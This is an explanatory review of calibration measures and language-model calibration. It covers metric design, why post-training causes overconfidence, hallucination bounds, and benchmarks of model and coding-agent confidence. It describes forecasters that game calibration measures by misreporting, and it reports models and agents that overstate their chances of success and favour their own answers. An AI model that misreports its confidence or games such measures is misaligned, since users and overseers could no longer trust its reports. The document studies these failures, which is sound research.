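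*Smooth calibration error*, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, needs only the record. Imagine an auditor who gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, multiplies each error (outcome minus forecast) by the weight, and takes the average. The auditor chooses weights that make this average as large as possible. With complete freedom, the auditor would choose 1 wherever events happen more often than forecast and −1 wherever they happen less often, and the result would be the unbinned ECE. For smooth calibration error, two weights may differ by no more than the forecasts do:

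smooth calibration error = the largest possible average of w(forecast) × (outcome − forecast), with |w(a) − w(b)| ≤ |a − b|

The weights for 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02. If the outcome is 1 when the forecast is 0.49 and 0 when the forecast is 0.51, the errors are 0.51 and −0.51, so the largest possible average weighted error is half of 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.005.

| Forecast when the event always / never happens | ECE | Brier score | Distance from calibration | Smooth calibration error |
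|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration that fits the recorded forecasts and outcomes, but the true distance can be much larger. In the example with special cases, smooth calibration error is 0.016, while the true distance could be 0.025 or 0.125. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes smooth calibration error as essentially the best approximation possible from forecasts and outcomes alone.

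People who prefer bins can use *interval calibration error*, which is the smallest sum of the binned error and the width of the widest bin over all choices of bins. Wide bins can still hide errors, but the added term penalizes their width.

### Measures that give no reason to misreport

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often get a better ECE by reporting other numbers. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which every case has a different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster never repeats a number, so ECE without bins compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least 1/3. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3 however many cases there are, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE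 of about 0.01 after 1,000 cases. Always saying 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated but also scores much better than honest forecasting.

Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration have a milder form of this fault. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never makes any of these measures worse and often improves them.

Their alternative is the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, or ATB. You pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1 and put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in another. In each bin, you add up the errors and square the total. For T forecasts,

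ATB = the average over q of [ (total error below q)² + (total error at or above q)² ] / T²

This works because the variances of independent outcomes add. If the forecaster is honest, the expected squared total in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over its cases. The sums for the two bins add to the same value wherever the boundary falls, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving cases between bins. Misreporting can only add bias, which raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged. The usual squared version of binned ECE lacks this property because it divides each squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin, so a forecaster can lower its expected error by concentrating its forecasts in one bin.

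The ten forecasts have an ATB of 0.01. If their probabilities were right, the ATB would average 0.016, so again there is no sign of miscalibration. But honesty may improve the score only slightly. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's expected ATB is about 4% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 0.5. ATB gives forecasters no reason to hide information but, unlike the Brier score, isn't designed to reward them much for having it.

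It also applies only to yes-or-no events. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) constructs measures for questions with several possible answers and shows that a truthful yes-or-no measure doesn't stay truthful when applied to a model's confidence in its chosen answer.

Hartline and colleagues assume that outcomes are independent and that the forecaster sees none of them until it has made all its forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) describes how a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can offset earlier errors in its record. Suppose rain is a coin flip each day for 100 days and then certain for another 100. An honest forecaster says 50% for the first 100 days and 100% for the rest. The number of rainy days in the first 100 will differ from 50 by about four on average, and the honest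 forecaster's later forecasts do not offset that error.

A dishonest forecaster says 62.5% from the start, which is too high. It keeps saying this for about 33 of the days when rain is certain, until about 83 of the first 133 days have been wet, and then switches to 100%. Its calibration record is almost perfect, although it didn't give the true probability on any of those 133 days. Scoring a random selection of days makes this trick much less useful. But *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure in this setting can both remove the incentive to misreport completely and distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Approximately truthful measures are still possible.

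### What the errors cost someone who trusts them

The harm from a calibration error depends on the decision being made. Suppose someone trusts the ten forecasts and can buy tickets for 75 cents that each pay $1 if an event happens. They buy a ticket for each of the five events with a forecast of 0.8, pay $3.75 and get $3 back. If the tickets cost 50 cents instead, they pay $2.50 and get $3 back. At that price they would have bought the same tickets with a forecast of 0.6, so the agent's overconfidence costs them nothing.

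*Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the most that someone could lose per forecast, on average, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, by trusting the forecasts instead of responding to each forecast value in the best possible way. Gopalan and Hu prove that this loss lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, and give examples near both ends of this range.

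Two agents with the same expected calibration error (ECE) can cause very different losses for people who act on their forecasts. Suppose one agent always says 50% about events that happen 55% of the time. Someone who guesses "no" unless the forecast is above 50% is right 45% of the time, when they could have been right 55% of the time, so the loss is 0.10. Suppose a second agent's forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. The ECE is 0.05 in both examples, but the loss from the same guessing rule is less than 0.003 in the second. An error only matters if it moves the forecast across the point where someone would change their decision, and for any one decision, only about a twentieth of the second agent's forecasts are close enough to that point.

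A low smooth calibration error gives no such protection. Suppose an event happens half the time, and the forecast is 0.49 whenever it happens and 0.51 whenever it doesn't. The smooth calibration error is only 0.005, but someone who guesses the outcome the forecast makes more likely will always be wrong. If they first add random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each forecast, they will be right 45% of the time, nearly as often as with a constant forecast of 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues prove a general guarantee. When smooth calibration error is low and suitable noise is added, acting on the forecasts leads to at most slightly more loss than acting on any nearby forecasts with similar noise.

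Like ECE, calibration decision loss can jump when predictions change slightly, and it takes a lot of data to estimate. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) presents the first measure that is both useful to decision-makers and possible to estimate accurately from a small sample.

### Why protecting users conflicts with honesty

Some measures set a weaker standard for forecasts used in decisions. *U-calibration* compares someone who trusts the forecasts with someone who ignores them and always takes the single action that turns out best overall. The first person's *regret* is how much worse they do than the second, and U-calibration is the largest regret over all decisions with bounded payoffs. Qiao and Zhao prove that even this standard conflicts with honesty when forecasts come one at a time. Any measure that always limits regret, and gives a small error to a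 forecaster who says 50% about fair coin flips, sometimes gives honest forecasters a much larger error than dishonest ones.

The proof uses events whose true probabilities stay very close to 50%. After each event that happens, the next probability is slightly higher, and after each one that doesn't, it is slightly lower. Each step is half the size of the one before, so all the later steps together can't undo it. The probabilities therefore converge to a final value, and the events that happened are exactly those whose probabilities were below it.

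An honest forecaster reports these probabilities. Anyone whose decision depends on whether the forecast is above the final value will then choose wrongly every time, so a measure that limits regret must give the honest forecaster a large error. But a forecaster who always says 50% gets a small error, because the events are almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips.

This sequence requires unrealistic precision, since after 30 events the steps are about a billionth of their original size. Qiao and Zhao show that adding a little random noise to each true probability largely removes the conflict. Their own measure, *step calibration error*, sums the errors of all forecasts at or below a threshold and takes the largest absolute total across all thresholds. When applied to a random selection of the forecasts, it limits regret and leaves forecasters little to gain from dishonesty.

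U-calibration does worse, because it also encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on half of all days and 80% on the other half. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead will almost always have a U-calibration error of zero over a long run, because people who trust those forecasts do at least as well as they would with any fixed action. An honest forecaster usually gets a small positive error, because chance makes some decisions at the margin turn out badly. Step calibration error detects the exaggeration, because over 100 days the 40% forecasts alone add up to 10 more wet days than expected.

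### Subgroups and discrimination

All these measures can miss errors that cancel out across different kinds of cases. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a disease for every patient. A tenth of patients have a medical history that raises their risk to 75%, and the rest have a risk of 25%. Overall, 30% of patients get the disease, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it gets every patient's risk wrong.

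*Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. It extends Dawid's tests on selected days to selected kinds of case. Gopalan and Hu explain that the choice of groups depends on the data and computing power available. Smaller groups reveal more specific errors but contain fewer cases, so chance affects the results more. Unlike ordinary calibration, multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups also guarantees that forecasts do well on many different measures of loss.

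*AUROC* measures how well an agent's forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, which calibration also doesn't measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. The ten forecasts give 24 pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't. The event that happened had the higher forecast in 12 pairs, had the lower forecast in two, and tied in ten, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

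AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Changing every 0.8 to 0.6 makes the agent perfectly calibrated on this record, but AUROC stays at 0.71. It also stays at 0.71 if every 0.8 becomes 0.99. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration when people rely on a model's stated confidence. But if someone only wants to know which answers to check first, only the order matters.

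An agent can score well on both calibration and AUROC without being able to judge its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, in which a confidence estimate based only on the question's difficulty did well on both measures. For example, a model might get half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. If it always states a confidence of 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But if it gives two different answers to the same question, both get the same confidence, so the confidence can't help you choose between them.

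## Why does training make language models calibrated, and then less so?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then, usually, by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, which post-training tends to damage.

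OpenAI published an early example in its 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that developers of later models did not repeat this comparison, so the current evidence comes mainly from open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With the same plain prompt, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained versions, although post-training raised accuracy by about 4 points. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 in the largest Llama model,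 but from 0.06 to 0.38 in the smallest Gemma.

### Why next-word training favours calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, the average negative log probability the model gives to each token of the training text, and miscalibration adds to that loss. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and raising the other answers in proportion, would lower the loss by about 0.03 bits a question. Training moves the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it should eventually make this correction, which doesn't require the model to learn anything new about the subject.

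Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the argument precise for whole texts. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Let P be the share of real text that falls in this set, and M the total probability that the model gives to the set. Increasing s lowers the surprise of texts in the set, which matters a share P of the time. But the rescaling raises the surprise of every text, by an amount that depends on M. At s = 1, the two effects combine to give

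rate of change of the loss = M − P

If M is 0.8 and P is 0.7, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the model's loss. Unless M equals P, some small change to s will lower the loss. So a model at a minimum of the loss must be calibrated in this sense, as long as its parameters allow roughly this adjustment.

This is a weak kind of calibration, because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it despite having learned nothing about language.

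The argument also assumes that training stops before the loss on new data starts to rise. Some image classifiers are severely overconfident, even though they learn by minimising the same kind of loss as language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how people train them. People who train classifiers care about accuracy and often continue after the loss on new data has started to rise, while people who train language models watch that loss closely and stop before it does.

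### Why a calibrated base model makes mistakes

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model calibrated in this sense must produce some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. Half of the texts to be judged come from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting the texts to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

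error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts and δ is the gap between M and P at this threshold.

The judge can err by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting valid text. Each falsehood it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model must write those falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of real text, calibration requires that it also reject about a tenth of the model's own writing. Rejected valid texts can make up at most V/E of the model's writing, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest of what the judge rejects must be false. The formula includes a 2 because each kind of error can occur in only half of the judge's cases.

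The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small. If the training data don't reveal someone's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the others.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate of how often this happens. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

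error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a million examples, the term containing N is 0.12, so the bound is loose. With a billion it is 0.005, and if a fifth of the examples are facts seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must make errors about 19% of the time. The bound is also nearly the best possible, because they describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once.

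Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". They warned that their bounds might not apply when one document contains several facts.

Calibration in that paper means a match between the model's writing and its training text, so the title is easy to misread. If people in that text answer 90% of birthday questions, a calibrated base model will also answer about 90% of them, including questions about people it has no information on. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked the information would be badly miscalibrated by this definition, though its confidence in the answers it did give could be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise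 says "I don't know", would never make anything up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, denies that hallucinations are inevitable, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) argues that miscalibration in the right direction can be useful.

Misspecification also causes errors that calibration can't prevent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, the best it can do is give "her" and "his" a probability of 50% each, so it is calibrated but wrong half the time.

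### From calibrated words to calibrated answers

Someone who asks a question usually cares more about what the answer means than how it is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence in a meaning by asking the same question 50 times and grouping the responses that mean the same thing. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

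Pretraining never refers to meanings, so it isn't obvious why it should produce semantic calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain type would lower its loss. One such adjustment is "whenever the largest group has 70% of the probability, scale down every wording in that group until the group has 60%".

The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, starts half of its responses with "Sydney" and the other half with "It's". After "It's", it continues with "Sydney" 40% of the time and "Canberra" 60% of the time, so its semantic confidence in Sydney is 70%. To lower this to 60% while keeping the ratio of "Sydney" to "It's Sydney" the same, it must start with "It's" 57% of the time and follow that with "Sydney" only 30% of the time. To make the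 first change, the model needs information, before it has written anything, about how each opening is likely to end.

The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a model can forecast its own distribution of answers from the question alone. This requires predicting which answers it is likely to give, but not which one is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such forecasts at every step, a small addition to the network could make all the necessary adjustments. They conjecture, but don't prove, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. They support this conjecture with proofs of weaker claims, so the case rests largely on their experiments.

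They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and accurate models were no better calibrated than inaccurate ones.

Base models that reasoned step by step before answering maths problems were poorly calibrated. The theory allows for this, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Unexpectedly, though, the models were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses.

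Researchers tested the mechanism more directly on base models of five sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. They gave each model a small add-on and trained the add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers. Where the add-on succeeded, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This is good evidence that a model's ability to predict its own answers matters for calibration, but it comes from one family of models and one set of problems. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. It doesn't predict calibration on questions chosen because people often get them wrong, since a base model will have learned the common mistakes.

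### Rewards for being right

Log loss rewards a model for giving the right probability, whereas most reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the right answer. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the first of two answers is right 60% of the time and the model has no way to tell which questions are the exceptions. If it gives the first answer with probability a, its expected reward is

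0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

which is highest when a = 1. Log loss is lowest when a = 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, and it ends up with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. This is what a user who wants the most right answers would choose, but it makes the probability useless as a measure of confidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in training on automatically checked answers, such as solutions to maths problems. Any mixture of correct responses earns the highest expected reward, so the paper goes slightly too far in claiming that a policy with the highest expected reward must give all its probability to one correct response. But nothing in the reward favours keeping the mixture. The paper also shows why calibration is hard to fix during this training.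 If a model's more confident responses are more often right, a training step that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, while an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The model had already been through post-training, so these increases reflect only the effect of additional training.

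Training on human preferences has a similar result. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from several stages of post-training. In all four families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between the version trained to imitate example conversations and the version then trained on preferences between answers. The rise averaged 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

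Moon's results suggest that preference training mostly *sharpens* the model's probabilities. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1, which keeps the answers in the same order. For example, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% when squared and rescaled. When Moon reversed the sharpening with a single number for each model, calibration error and AUROC were almost the same before and after preference training. The models had apparently kept their information about which answers were likely to be right. But the four model families are related and share much of their preference data, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

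Training on example conversations should harm calibration less, because it uses log loss, as pretraining does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base version and the one trained on examples were much better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an analysis in which Chiwei Zhu and others identified instruction tuning and artificial training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Good calibration on the example conversations also doesn't guarantee good calibration on a test of general knowledge.

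These arguments concern token probabilities, but a separate cause may affect the confidence that models express in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Jixuan Leng and others, who found that the networks developers use to score answers during training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether they are right or wrong. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence.

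### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models make the problem worse. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers this way. The tenth gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still score such an admission below a fairly good answer that contains falsehoods.

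They propose taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the aim is for a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 points, and therefore a threshold of 80%, to evaluate products that look up documents before answering.

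A model that guesses can still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it guesses a birthday and adds that it is probably wrong. The usual scoring also gives no credit for vague answers, which encourages overconfidence. "September 30" might be right, while "sometime in autumn" will probably be marked wrong even if it's true. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The variation suggests that its probabilities were spread over many dates, yet each response gave only a date, with no sign of doubt.

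The arithmetic of the scoring rule is beyond dispute, but it is much less certain how much the rule contributes to real models' overconfidence, because Kalai and colleagues support that link with a survey of tests, not an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the result. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four training methods that already reward abstention, but notes that evaluation still counts answers only as right or wrong.

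Stating a penalty in the prompt has little effect on small models that weren't trained to respond to it. Moon gave an equivalent rule to 12 versions of the four open families. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more often, but they abstained 5.5 percentage points less. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%, but moving the threshold from 50% to 90% still changed abstention by less than a percentage point. The models had learned to abstain on request but not to compare their chances of being right with a threshold. Moon also reports that in a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they would still have scored better by never answering.

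Training a model on the penalty has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts to train one model to follow any threshold in its prompt. Researchers blamed the poor results on noisy training and the limited capacity of a single model. A new scoring rule would change which models look best, but developers would still need a way to train models that do well on it.

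### More confidence in its own answers

Chat assistants receive conversations in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, using this format with the post-trained models raised their average ECE from 0.19 to 0.22, a much smaller change than post-training had caused. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, the format made calibration worse for some models and better for others.

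The format has a larger effect when a model rates an answer that already appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when they asked if the answer was correct, a percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher each measure was on MMLU when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

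| Measure of confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

In this test, the researchers put all four options for each question into the assistant's turn, one after another, so an answer's position carried no information about whether it was right. A model might reasonably be more confident in an answer it had chosen itself, since models are right more often than chance, but that reason didn't apply here. The four confidences should have added up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

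The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that moving the answer improved calibration. Only one option in four was right, so the correct average confidence was 25%, and the models were well above that with the answer in either position. Almost any change to the prompt that lowered their confidence would have lowered their ECE, even if it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

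The gap also appeared on questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points depending on the test and the measure. It was small for some models, such as the larger Qwen and Gemma models, which mostly showed gaps of less than 4 points on the GSM8K maths problems. This may be because the problems were easy for these models, which had high confidence in nearly every answer.

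Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias" and point out that sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers. They suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as a reason to believe it. Another plausible source is the training conversations, in which the assistant's turns mostly contain answers that somebody considered good. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured the effect only in finished chat models, not across the stages of training.

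## How well do current models and agents judge their own chances?

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For their preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how sure they were of their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident but right only 79% of the time. Weighting each set by its number of questions lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points.

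All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Five are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six are chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table shows averages over all 11 models for five of the question sets.

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
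|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. It also appears within the logic puzzles, which were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models, got at least 95% of them right and were 94% confident on average. The other seven got 37% right and were 78% confident. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form. They also dropped 54 responses that hedged with words such as "maybe", which may have removed some real expressions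 of uncertainty.

In HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, and about half of those answers were false. The prompt described each answer as the model's own, so the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may have raised the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, while o3 gave them 54%. o3's confidence was lower than its accuracy on five of the six question sets, though on one the gap was only about a tenth of a point. On the reading passages, its confidence was 76% and its accuracy was 98%.

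A perfectly calibrated agent can still show a hard-easy effect, meaning overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right but can't tell them apart. If it always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But someone who later sorts the questions by difficulty will find it overconfident by 30 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the effect, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. To find out whether a model makes an avoidable error, researchers need questions whose difficulty the model can detect.

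### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed *LifeEval* to test how well a model judges its chances of being right. The model is told that an American man or woman has lived to at least a certain age. It guesses the age at which that person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess is more likely to be within 20 years of the truth than within 1, particularly for someone who is already 80.

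The researchers don't need to wait for anyone to die, because official US life tables give the chance of dying at each age. For any guess,

true probability = the sum over all ages in the range of (chance of living to that age) × (chance of dying at that age)

Suppose, with invented figures, that people who reach 100 have a 30% chance of dying at that age, and that the chance is 35% for those who reach 101 and 40% for those who reach 102. A model that guesses that someone aged 100 will die at 101, give or take a year, is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 73%. The researchers compare the model's stated confidence with this probability, so random variation in individual deaths doesn't affect the result.

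With a 1-year range, the 11 models were 34% confident on average, but their guesses had only a 10% chance of being right. With a 20-year range, they were 81% confident and the true chance was 92%. The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models:

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
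| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups made almost equally good guesses, and the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8%. The groups differed in how well their confidence matched the quality of their guesses. In the last row, the difficulty of a question is 100% minus the true probability of the best possible guess. A model that gave every question the same confidence would score about 1 in that row, because its accuracy would fall as difficulty rose but its confidence would not. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the width of the range.

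Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each written explanation for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of memorisation in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from the Claude models. On answers with no sign of memorisation, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. The three models with the most signs of memorisation contributed fewer than 50 of these answers each, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 contributed 692, with an ECE of 0.037, so at least one reasoning model was well calibrated without recalling the tables.

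The advantage of reasoning models was smaller on easy questions. On SciQ, the average ECE was about 0.06 for both groups, and on the reading passages it was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.15 for chat models. A model that writes out its working may be able to estimate the spread of human lifespans, but it has no similar way to calculate the chance that it misread a passage.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

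A coding agent takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software problems. The tasks required changes to an average of 107 lines of code in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

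For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the work, the estimator read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, the set of changes the agent proposed. It could explore the code but had no access to the test results. In a variant of this last stage, the estimator was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

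| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

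The Brier scores show that these estimates would be of little help to a user. Answering 50% for every task would score 0.25, and all the estimates made before or after the work did worse. The best of these, from Claude Opus 4.5 when looking for bugs, scored 0.26. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 before the work because it was almost certain of success on every task and failed 78% of them.

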